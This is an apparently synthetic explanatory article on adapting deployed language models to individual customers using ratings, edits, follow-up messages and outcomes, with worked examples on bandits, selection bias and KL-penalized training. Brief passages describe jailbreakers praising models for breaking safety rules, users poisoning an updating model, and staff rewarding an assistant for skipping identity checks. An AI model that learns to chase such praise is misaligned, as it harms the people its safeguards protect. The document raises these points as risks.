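# Personalizing deployed AI models to individual customers with feedback from their own use

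## How a deployed model can learn from its own use

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and deploying one means making it available to the public or to paying clients. Developers usually finish training a model before they deploy it, so a law firm and a secondary school that subscribe to the same product get the same model, and their corrections don't change it. Personalization means adapting the model to one customer, which can be a person or an organization. It can use information from the customer's own use of the model, such as ratings, corrections, and which drafts people keep or throw away.

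### The feedback loop

Suppose an online furniture store and a firm that sells payroll software to small businesses license the same customer-support assistant. The customer here is the firm, not the shopper or bookkeeper who writes in. Each firm receives a refund request five days after the deadline. The assistant drafts a polite refusal, and a support employee checks it before it goes out.

At the furniture shop, the staff member deletes the refusal and offers store credit, because keeping the customer matters more to the shop than winning the argument. The staff member at the payroll company sends the refusal unchanged, because the contracts allow no exceptions. Each firm's software logs the question, the draft, the text that was sent and, a week later, whether the person reopened the case. The assistant learns from this log, so next time it drafts an offer of store credit for the shop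 and a refusal for the payroll company. The software then logs the reactions to those drafts, and the assistant learns from them in the same way.

An engineer can change a model's next response by training the model or by changing its context, the text it receives along with the question. For example, the engineer could turn the shop's log into one line of instructions about late refunds and have the software put that line before every question. The model itself would stay the same. Similarly, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot's model that it did well does not change its internals, and that when Anthropic's Claude appears to remember a user, the product has stored notes in a separate database that the model can look up.

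### Weights, policies and rewards

A neural network consists of units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them little by little until the network's output becomes useful, and whatever the model has learned sits in those numbers. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from weights somebody has already trained and adjusts them on a smaller, more specific body of data. The base model is the shared model that both firms start from, before any adaptation to either. (Some researchers keep the term for a network that has only learned to predict the next piece of text.)

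Post-training turns a next-word predictor into a useful assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, where it learns from people's choices between answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result.

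Learning by imitation requires an example of a good answer. The shop's log sometimes contains one, the reply that the staff member wrote instead. Often it contains only a sign of how good the model's reply was, such as a reopened case. Reinforcement learning can work from this kind of feedback alone. The model produces responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward responses more probable. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability in a given context. Developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the reward for responses that no customer has reacted to yet.

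A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what this does for the two firms. Let the reward be 1 when staff send a draft unchanged and 0 when they replace it, let only two drafts be possible, and let staff keep them at these rates:

| Draft | Furniture shop keeps it | Payroll company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the refund | 20% | 90% |
| Offer store credit | 90% | 10% |

A policy that offers credit with probability p earns an average reward of 0.2 + 0.7p at the shop and 0.9 − 0.8p at the payroll company. Training on the shop's log alone pushes p up to 1, and training on the payroll company's log alone pushes it down to 0. Each firm then gets 0.9. A single policy trained on both logs in equal parts, with no information about which firm it is serving, earns an average of 0.55 − 0.05p. This is highest at p = 0, so the assistant never offers credit and the shop's staff rewrite four drafts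 in five. The training has worked correctly, but the payroll company's preference is slightly stronger, so never offering credit gives the highest average reward.

Adapting the model separately for each firm makes up the difference between 0.55 and 0.9. One line of context stating each firm's refund rule would do the same, so when a vendor credits such a gain to retraining, the gain may not have required it.

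### What counts as self-generated feedback

Self-generated feedback consists of deployment signals and the model's own judgments of its logged outputs. A deployment signal is any record from the system's use that indicates how well the system did, such as a rating, an edit or a reopened case. An example of the model's own judgment is when the assistant rereads last week's refund conversations and grades them against the shop's rules. People still do much of the work of producing this feedback, but unlike purchased labels, it accumulates in the course of ordinary business.

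Developers can buy labels by hiring annotators to compare or correct answers. Annotators get instructions and all answer the same question, so their labels are comparatively easy to interpret. The staff member's edit reflects what her particular furniture shop wants, which an annotator may not know, and it costs nothing extra because she had to send a reply anyway. But her edit is harder to interpret, because she wasn't trying to teach the model anything and may only have been fixing the tone.

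A profile is different again, since the customer fills it in deliberately. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* shows a "Customize ChatGPT" form with fields for a preferred name, an occupation and desired traits such as "chatty" or "witty". The form records stated preferences, which stay the same even if a customer who chose "witty" later deletes every joke the model writes. Memory features fall somewhere in between. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. Notes derived from a user's corrections count as self-generated feedback, but the product stores them as text and not in the weights.

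A developer can also use the same logs to periodically retrain one model for everybody, pooling the reactions of all its customers and shipping the new version to all of them. The model then learns from its own use but still isn't personalized to each customer, as in the toy case where the shop lost out.

Some feedback from one customer belongs in the shared model. Arjun Karanam, a co-founder of the start-up Trajectory, sorts feedback by how widely it applies. In *Continual Learning*, he says that a tool call that keeps failing is relevant to everybody, so training should fix it in the model. A single user's request never to use a certain feature should stay in the context, and so should a passing fact such as a company's delisting from the stock exchange. For feedback between these extremes, he expects training for each organization, and possibly for each of that organization's customers.

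### The case for learning after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue most explicitly that a deployed model should keep learning. They criticize what they call the train-then-fix paradigm, in which developers train a policy, freeze it on release and retrain it once its performance has dropped too far. One of their examples is AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The paradigm suited AlphaGo because the rules of Go never change.

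The argument starts from the claim that the deployed agent cannot be optimal. There are exceptions: one checkers engine has provably solved its game, and further learning would not improve it. Most real environments, though, contain more than any finite network can represent, or more than any affordable amount of training can cover. The second premise is that a reward signal remains available after release, as when a coding assistant's users accept or ignore its suggestions. Behdin and colleagues call a deployment that meets both conditions "measurable". They then describe four ways in which the world keeps moving away from the training data, all of which the support desks could run into:

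1. The agent's own actions change its surroundings. Once the shop's assistant has offered credit for a few months, more shoppers ask for it.
2. The surroundings change for other reasons, such as a new tax year or the Christmas rush.
3. The goals change. The shop runs short of cash and tells its staff to stop giving credit.
4. Situations come up that no training run contained.

If no policy an agent can reach is best in every situation that may arise, and the agent keeps receiving a signal of how well its current policy is doing, then it performs worse than it could if it ignores that signal. This conclusion rests on a definition that David Abel and colleagues proposed in 2023, under which a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. The best agents are those that score highest among the agents that the available policies and learning rule allow.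 A learning rule is a function from everything the agent has done and observed to a probability distribution over policies. An agent has stopped learning once it settles on one policy for all future interactions, so a problem is continual only if every agent that stops is worse than one that keeps learning.

An assistant's imperfection doesn't by itself justify endless learning. If refund disputes never changed, training could stop once it found the best policy the assistant could reach. Endless learning becomes worthwhile when the disputes also change. Behdin and colleagues partly answer this objection by citing a 2007 result by Richard Sutton and colleagues, in which a learner that kept following its recent experience did better than one that converged, even in a fixed environment, because its observations left out part of what was going on. A support assistant probably has similarly incomplete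 information most of the time. Still, how much a firm gains depends on how fast its circumstances change and how noisy each update is, and the definition settles neither.

The evidence from industry comes mainly from two cases. One is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it to raise the expected reward of a single suggestion, J(θ) = E[R(s, a)], where s is the situation, a is a suggestion drawn from the policy and θ are the weights. This is the average reward from the refund example. Their method needs on-policy data, meaning reactions to suggestions from the version they are about to update. Each update makes the older data stale, so they release a new version and collect fresh reactions in cycles of one and a half to two hours. The model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.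 If both figures compare the same two versions, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was about a fifth fewer interruptions.

In the other case, the ride-hailing company Lyft began in 2021 to match drivers with riders using a policy that updates itself from the outcomes. Lyft tested it by alternating between policies in live operation, and reported more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. Its engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

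These are good reasons to think that learning from use can be worthwhile. They are weaker evidence for learning from one customer's use, because both companies trained a shared policy on everybody's reactions. A single customer also produces far less data. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor receives at least 25 million in a single cycle, and a furniture shop with 200 support cases a day would need more than three centuries to log as many. A method for single customers has to learn far more from each reaction, or rely on the base model for most of what it needs.

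Behdin and colleagues count periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, but they object that people outside the agent decide when it happens. They allow that learning through the context could also qualify, though they leave open whether a finite context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which of its actions led to a good outcome. A firm could therefore accept their whole argument and still keep the model's weights frozen, updating a page of notes in its context every night.

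### The case for a frozen model

The main objection is that a company can test a frozen model before release, catalogue its failures and rely on those findings for as long as the model stays in service. Behdin and colleagues reply that the findings go out of date because the world changes around the model. A frozen model either degrades, sometimes unsafely, or needs people to repair it, which has its own risks. They point to research on safe reinforcement learning and advise companies to monitor a learning system continually and keep a fallback policy ready.

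The phrase "exhaustively tested", which Behdin and colleagues use to state the objection, is too strong for a language model because nobody can try every message a person might type. But their reply does not answer a weaker version of the objection. Suppose the payroll company checks in March that the assistant does not reveal one client's salaries to another. If the model is frozen, the company is still running the model it tested when June comes, even if the questions have shifted somewhat. After twelve weekly updates, it is running a different one. Behdin and colleagues show that freezing doesn't keep a system safe indefinitely, but not that a test result carries over from one update to the next. With separate models for the two firms, weekly updates produce 104 versions a year to check.

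Transformer notes that if a model updated every time a user reacted, malicious users could easily teach it racism, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Transformer therefore considers frozen weights a good thing, given current models' capabilities.

The second premise is also open to doubt. Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to deployments where the signal "exists and can be trusted", and they count click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback. That assumption is optimistic for a support desk, where a refund case can stay closed because the shopper was satisfied or because she gave up.

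### Who sells it at the end of 2026

Several young companies now offer this kind of learning as a product, and most of what is known about their systems comes from the companies. Trajectory is the best documented. Chowdhry (2026), in *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning*, reported its launch in May and described a platform for training large models on interactions, corrections, retries and edits from product use. Sequoia later led a larger round at a valuation of $300 million. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report in *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, gives its size as $45 million, while AI Engineer gives $40 million and dates the round to August.

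Trajectory's customers are firms. UA.News reports that a business connects an open-source model to its own applications and collects feedback on the results, and Trajectory retrains the model on that feedback. The legal-software company Harvey and the finance company Rogo already use the platform. The customer closest to the running example is Decagon, which makes support assistants. Infobae reports that Trajectory analyses conversations that Decagon's assistant could not resolve and passed to a human operator, and uses them to reduce similar failures. Michael Elabd, another co-founder, claims that human involvement in the training makes the approach safer than fully autonomous self-improvement. That seems plausible, but he is describing his own company's product, and human involvement could mean anything from reviewing each update to rating an answer with a thumbs-up.

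Specialists cited by Infobae say that a model with weekly updates is not yet learning continually. Trajectory's founders say that they are at an early stage and aim for almost instantaneous updates. Some customers' contracts forbid training on their data. Karanam's answer is to generate synthetic data that resembles the customer's and train on that instead.

Noeri, whose co-chief executives are the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, has raised $110 million. In *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri promises firms specialized models that learn from their own traffic with "little labeled data needed" and that remain the firms' property. The company says its systems also refine their own tools, and that it measures quality and cost on the customer's own work, not on a public benchmark. That would be the right measurement for a buyer, but it makes claims of improvement hard for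 anyone else to check.

First Person Labs seems to focus on individuals. Hornstein describes it as a seven-month-old start-up that wants to personalize models further than ChatGPT's memory or Claude Code's notes do. Older companies sell related services. Microsoft's *The signals loop*, for example, recommends that businesses capture user interactions in real time and build continuous learning into their products.

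Not all the sellers trust the simplest signals. Karanam calls thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons "incredibly noisy" and says people who use coding agents tend to accept everything, then discover five commits (saved code changes) later that something broke. He would rather products record edits, undos and retries. Among such signals, he distinguishes corrections, which show what the right answer looked like, from angry messages and abandoned sessions, which show only that something went wrong.

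## What customer behaviour does and does not reveal

When a support employee at the furniture shop keeps a draft or clicks a thumbs-down, the software records what she did. To turn the record into a reward, a developer has to infer what she thought of the draft, and sometimes whether she was right. Signals differ in how easy they make this inference, how soon they arrive, and how much of the traffic they cover.

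### Ratings

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records one person's verdict on one response. It arrives within seconds and is easy to interpret, but few people give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google uses internally. The 372 developers in the sample wrote about 36,000 messages to it and rated about 200 of its replies, or 0.6%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give ratings. At the Google rate, the furniture shop's 200 daily cases would produce about one rating a day.

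*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives three criteria for choosing a signal to train on: there should be enough of it, it should correlate with long-term satisfaction, and it should be clearly positive or negative. The paper uses a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Hearts are rare, but they correlate with users coming back, and a large platform still collects plenty. A single customer usually produces too little feedback to meet the first criterion. A rating also gives no reason, so the shop's one thumbs-down could be about the refund decision or the greeting.

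Asking people directly gets more answers. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020) compared voice assistant users' yes-or-no answers with the judgments of trained annotators, and the two agreed in 97.4% of 4,729 cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79. Part of that agreement comes from which users were asked. The assistant had no chance to ask users who interrupted it and told it to stop, and they were mostly dissatisfied.

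### Accepting, editing and keeping

Implicit behaviour shows what people did with the output. Software can log it for nearly every response without asking customers for feedback. An acceptance can be logged immediately, but it can take days to find out whether somebody kept or deleted a paragraph.

Nam and colleagues point out that acceptance rates work for autocompletion but much less well for conversation, where there is often nothing to accept. For example, a developer who asks why a test fails reads the explanation and moves on. An edit is more informative, but an employee may have changed the refund decision in the model's draft only because the shopper had just phoned with new information, in which case the model could not have written a better draft.

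Other signs are less deliberate. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists several for voice assistants, including cancelling a request, rephrasing it, interrupting the reply and leaving before the task is complete. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* investigates mouse movement and eye tracking. Products could already record mouse movement at scale, but few users have the equipment for eye tracking.

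### Follow-up messages

People often respond to a bad answer by writing back. The message arrives within minutes and may contain the correction.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 chat models. One of them read the first 300 conversations that had more than one exchange, and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in all:

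| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error only | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues were not surprised that users gave little praise, because users can get a better answer by correcting a model but not by thanking it.

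They then had an open model search 334,319 conversations, and it marked 173,859 passages as feedback. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, the same method marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. If that holds for the large set, about 75,000 of the passages are real feedback. Some of the errors are debatable. In one, a user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a generic answer, and then asked whether they could make it on their own computer. The follow-up could be a new question or a sign that the first answer left something out.

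Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *WildFeedback*, using WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and ChatGPT. They gave GPT-4 nine criteria for satisfaction, such as gratitude and praise, and nine for dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision and complaints about factual errors. GPT-4 found a signal in 12.8% of 148,715 conversations, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators fairly well for satisfaction (kappa 0.69) but less well for dissatisfaction (0.50), the more common signal. The resulting dataset has 20,281 examples, each pairing a response that fits the user's stated wishes with one that does not. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset probably over-represents unhappy users.

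In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report a much higher figure. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages. They reused 75 conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, which would inflate the count, but feedback was even denser in the other 34, which they drew at random from WildChat. The gap between their figure and GPT-4's 12.8% therefore probably comes from what each team counted and how it searched. Liu and colleagues counted rephrasings and requests for clarification. They also tested automatic detection with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, which found only 36% of the feedback they had found by hand.

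The tone of a message is a cruder signal. Nam and colleagues used a model to classify the sentiment of developers' messages. About 7% were negative and 1% positive, which still gave 13 times as many signals as the thumbs ratings. The labels matched human ones in 75% of a checked sample, after the team dealt with pasted error messages, which the classifier tended to misclassify as anger. They note that tone reflects what the developer believes about the answer. A developer can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

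### Whether one user's feedback helps other users

Liu and colleagues found the feedback informative about users but unreliable for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, once using only the original request and once also using the complaint, and then fine-tuned small models on each set of rewrites. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, when the rewrites had used the complaint, and 6.38 when they had not. On WildBench, which consists of longer and more complex real requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaint and 28.0 without it. The model had scored 26.0 on WildBench before fine-tuning, so learning from the complaints made it worse there. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow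 clear instructions less closely.

In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read them and found users congratulating the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of following its safety rules, and praised it to encourage more of the same. Rewarding the model for praise would then push it towards harmful answers.

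In September 2026 the team behind the 2024 study replied. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is good and that the usual tests are biased against it. They planted errors in 500 good answers, in four different ways, and asked models to improve the results with and without a simulated user's comment. They repeated this with 1,000 pieces of real feedback. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then decided whether each revision had dealt with the user's point:

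| Data and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real feedback, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback, small model | 26% | 53% |

They also took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked the judge to pick the better of the two revisions or declare a tie, without showing it the feedback. On the real data, it chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. If benchmark judges make the same mistake, a model that has learned from feedback can improve without its score going up.

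The results on planted errors are convincing, because there was a known fault to repair and the judge's verdicts agreed well with human ones (kappa 0.81). On real feedback, agreement fell to 0.24, so the rise from 70% to 89% is much less certain. The test also somewhat favours feedback, because it counts a revision as successful if it does what the user asked for, and only one of the two revising models had that information.

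The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. When Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare the two kinds of rewrite, the one that used the complaint won 19% of comparisons when they gave the model only the original request and 48% when they added the complaint. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often preferred the generic answer until they gave it a checklist of what the user wanted. In all three studies, a judge without information about what the user wanted undervalued the answer written for that user.

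This matters more for personalization than for training a shared model. Before their test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out feedback that would not apply to everybody, such as a user's follow-up request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Only 47.9% of the real feedback passed the filter. They note that the rest might be useful for personalization. For a model that serves only this user, the vegan request may be the most valuable part of the log.

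### Later outcomes

An outcome such as an escalated call or a reopened case is closer to what a firm is paying for, which is to have the problem solved. Support software can record an outcome for every case, including those that nobody rated. But outcomes arrive late. If the shop waits a week to see whether cases reopen and also updates its assistant every week, each outcome reflects a version that it has already replaced. An outcome also applies to the whole case, so it is hard to tell which of six messages caused the shopper to come back.

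Chat logs often don't show the outcome. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations in which people asked an assistant what to buy. In 49 of them, the user never returned to the subject. One of the other 18 users rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away, but no user said whether they had bought anything. To learn that, a developer would also need the shop's sales records.

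Whether a customer stays is the slowest signal. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of developers' messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four. Developers with a more positive tone were slightly more likely to return, but the correlation was 0.15, too weak to predict what any one developer will do. The team also excluded developers who had made ten or fewer requests, which left out anyone who tried the assistant once and gave up.

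### The model's judgment of its own logs

A model can grade every logged response within minutes, at the cost of running the model. The grade measures how well the response fits the model's interpretation of a criterion. It can't reflect anything missing from the log, such as the shopper's phone call.

Models also have trouble detecting their own mistakes. In a 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the larger revising model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge pairs of answers from the smaller one, only one of which had fixed the planted error. It picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could repair the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback. Self-grading is therefore least reliable in the cases where a customer's correction would be most useful.

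A language model can also favour its own writing. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared comments written by teaching assistants with comments written by a language model. The model scored its own comments higher than human raters did, and the teaching assistants' comments lower.

Asking a model to classify a customer's reaction is safer than asking it whether the answer was good. When GPT-4 labels "that's wrong" as dissatisfaction, the customer has still judged the answer, and anyone can check the label against the text. If GPT-4 grades the answer directly, the grade includes no feedback from the customer.

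### Selection bias

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 responses and 800 of them satisfy the person who asked. If satisfied people leave a rating 2% of the time and annoyed people 10% of the time, the log will contain 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones. The approval rate in the log is then 16 out of 36, or 44%, even though everyone rated honestly and 80% of the responses were satisfactory. This error is selection bias, which arises here because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating.

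Inverse-propensity weighting can correct this. The propensity of a response is the probability that it gets a rating, and the method counts each rating as 1 divided by that probability. A positive rating here stands for 1/0.02 = 50 responses and a negative one for 1/0.10 = 10. That gives 16 × 50 = 800 satisfied and 20 × 10 = 200 annoyed, so the estimate is back at 80%. In general,

Q = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ/Pᵢ,

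where the sum runs over the rated responses, N is the number of all responses, Yᵢ is 1 for a positive rating and 0 for a negative one, and Pᵢ is the propensity. It is right on average because response i enters the sum with probability Pᵢ and then counts 1/Pᵢ times, so the two cancel.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan et al., 2016) applied this method to film recommendations, where the bias is in the opposite direction because people mostly watch and rate films they like. Every propensity has to be above zero, since weighting can't correct for people who never rate. The corrected estimate also varies more. In the example, four extra positive ratings could easily occur by chance, but they would raise the estimate from 80% to 100%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias. The same four ratings would then raise it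 only to 83%.

The larger difficulty is that the engineer usually doesn't know the 2% and the 10%. These three situations all produce the same log:

| True satisfaction | Satisfied people who rate | Annoyed people who rate | Positive ratings | Negative ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 16 | 20 |
| 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 16 | 20 |
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% | 16 | 20 |

The engineer can't correct the bias by estimating a single propensity from the log. The log has 36 ratings in 1,000 responses, or 3.6%, and applying that rate to everybody gives 44% again. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) explain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that there are three unknowns (satisfaction and the two rating rates) but only two equations. They simulated biased ratings on a public dataset where 62% of the responses were good. The raw ratings gave an estimate of 26%. Weighting by each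 topic's overall rating rate raised it only to 38%, because annoyed users still rated more often within each topic.

More clicks of the same kind don't solve this, so the engineer has to bring in outside knowledge. It is enough to know the ratio k of an annoyed person's chance of leaving a rating to a satisfied person's. The odds of satisfaction are then k × 16/20. A ratio of 5 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is the correct 80%. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest a default ratio of about 2.5 for typical products, which would give 67%. In their simulation, rough assumptions of this sort produced an estimate of 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72% that contained the true value. But when they simulated no difference between happy and unhappy raters, the same assumptions put the estimate off by 12.5 points, while the raw average was off by 2.5.

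A small random sample is a better source of outside knowledge. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a few unbiased ratings to correct the estimated propensities, though such ratings are costly to collect. If the shop asked 100 randomly chosen people and all of them answered, it could estimate its satisfaction rate with a standard error of about four percentage points. Each firm would need its own sample, because the payroll company's staff may click at quite different rates from staff elsewhere. Without these samples, a vendor could mistake a firm that complains more for one that it serves worse.

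### Hard cases

People sometimes accept a flawed answer because fixing it isn't worth their time. Suppose an employee at the shop reads a draft with a clumsy second paragraph. Fixing it would take three minutes, and she has forty cases waiting, so she sends it as it is. The log records an acceptance, but we can infer only that the flaw bothered her less than three minutes of work would have. A draft with flaws too small to be worth fixing is logged the same way as a perfect one. When she is busier, she leaves larger flaws unfixed, so acceptance can go up in the Christmas rush even if the drafts are no better.

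*Bsmooth* (2016) tried to measure this effect in a system that suggested default meanings for ambiguous search terms. A comparison of people's behaviour with their explicit feedback showed a bias of only about 5% towards accepting the default. The bias may be larger for letters, because rewriting a letter takes much more effort than choosing another meaning from a list. The shop could get its own figure by having someone review a random sample of accepted drafts without time pressure.

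When a user leaves without comment, it is hard to tell whether they were satisfied. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* counts abandonment as a sign of dissatisfaction, while *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* found that most silent users were satisfied. Both can be right, because a silent user may have got what they needed or given up. Such silence is common. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) wanted to train on follow-up messages from about 20,000 WildFeedback conversations, but had to drop around 6,000 that ended after one reply.

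People who leave for good also distort later surveys. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which 60% of users are satisfied and the dissatisfied ones are 30 percentage points less likely to return. If all 60 satisfied users out of 100 return and 28 of the other 40 do, a survey of those remaining will find 60 of 88 satisfied, or 68%. This makes the assistant look better than it is, whereas voluntary ratings made the one in the earlier example look worse. A model adapted to a single person has no other users to average over, so if that person leaves, the feedback stops, and the last entry in the log may be an ordinary question that shows no dissatisfaction.

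**The buyer and the employees.** At the payroll company, the customer is the company, but its employees produce most of the signals. Suppose the assistant can write a short reply or a thorough one. Employees send 90% of the short replies unchanged and only 60% of the thorough ones, which take longer to check. Of the short replies, 30% lead to a reopened case, against 10% of the thorough ones. A reward for unchanged drafts teaches the assistant to write short replies, and a reward for cases that stay closed teaches it to write thorough ones. (These numbers are invented.)

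The two signals measure what different people want. Neither is a biased sample of the other, so inverse-propensity weighting can't settle which to follow. Liu and colleagues leave open whose preferences a model should follow, and Shi and colleagues aim for those of the majority of users. In a firm, most users are employees, and some of them might praise an assistant for skipping an identity check that the company requires, much as the jailbreakers praised theirs. But if the company counted only reopened cases, it would lose what its employees know, for instance that the thorough replies confuse clients, who stop writing in and leave their cases closed.

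## How a signal from use becomes a change in the model

Logged ratings, edits and replies have no effect on their own; a learning rule has to turn them into an update. The simplest rules choose among a few ready-made options and count how often each one succeeds. The most detailed rules use a customer's written reply to adjust the probability of every word in the answer the customer was replying to.

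### Choosing among ready-made options

Netflix has several pictures it can show for many of its films and series. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (Basilico, 2018) describes how the company learned which one to show each member. Netflix used a contextual bandit, a system that in each round observes a context (the member, the device and the page), chooses an action (a picture) and receives a reward (the member watches the title and enjoys it). The name comes from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts and can play only one at a time.

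The system gets feedback only on the picture it shows. If a member ignores the lead actor's face, the log doesn't show whether a car chase would have worked better. The system therefore has to explore, which means sometimes showing a picture other than the one with the best results so far. In Basilico's example, picture A has led to 2 plays in 4 showings, B to 0 in 2 and C to 1 in 3. If the system always showed A from then on, its estimate for C would still be based on only three showings.

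One remedy is to pick a picture at random a small fraction of the time. This is simple, but the system keeps showing bad pictures at the same rate forever. Thompson sampling wastes fewer showings. The system keeps a probability distribution over each picture's true success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and shows the picture with the highest draw. In Basilico's example the draws are 0.38 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.59 for C, so the system shows C. The member plays the title, and C's record improves to 2 in 4. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and bad pictures rarely get the highest draw.

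Netflix personalizes the choice by predicting each picture's reward from the context. Basilico reports that the method succeeded in a live test, that Netflix rolled it out to more than 130 million members, and that it helped lesser-known titles most. The slides don't include the size of the gain. Yan (2021) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search* that Netflix preferred a bandit to periodic retraining because, with retraining, members keep seeing worse pictures while the company collects data, trains a model and tests it.

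The late-refund problem also fits this form. The context is the firm, the actions are "refuse" and "offer credit", and the reward is 1 if staff send the draft unchanged. One shared bandit can therefore learn to offer credit at the furniture shop and to refuse at the payroll company. A bandit could also choose among five reply templates, but it stops working when the assistant writes freely. Even with only ten plausible words at each of 100 positions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies, so the same reply will almost never appear twice and there are no repeated results to count. The learning rule has to apply what it learns from one reply to similar ones, which it can do by changing the model's weights.

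### Training against a reward model

The standard method for free text starts with comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same request and pick one. A reward model r learns to give each response a score, so that the probability of people preferring response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The policy π then trains to maximize

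E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the request, y is a response drawn from π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

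where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it becomes large when π often gives responses that π_ref almost never gave.

A policy that only maximizes reward may sacrifice other things people want, such as grammatical text (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024, *KTO*). The reward model is a proxy trained on a limited set of responses, so its scores are less trustworthy for responses unlike those.

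The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Multiply each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model offers store credit in 10% of late-refund cases, and use the furniture shop's keep rates as rewards, 0.9 for credit and 0.2 for a refusal:

| β | Offers credit | KL | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0 | 0.27 |
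| 1 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 2.24 | 0.89 |

With β at 0.5, the shop still gets a refusal in 69% of cases, although its staff delete most of these refusals. The penalty therefore limits personalization most for customers whose wishes differ most from the base model's behavior. A vendor who uses the same β for every customer will serve conventional customers better than unusual ones.

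Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the method as often unstable, and slow because the model has to generate new responses throughout training. A reward model also needs a lot of data, such as the heart reactions that Meta pooled across its platform.

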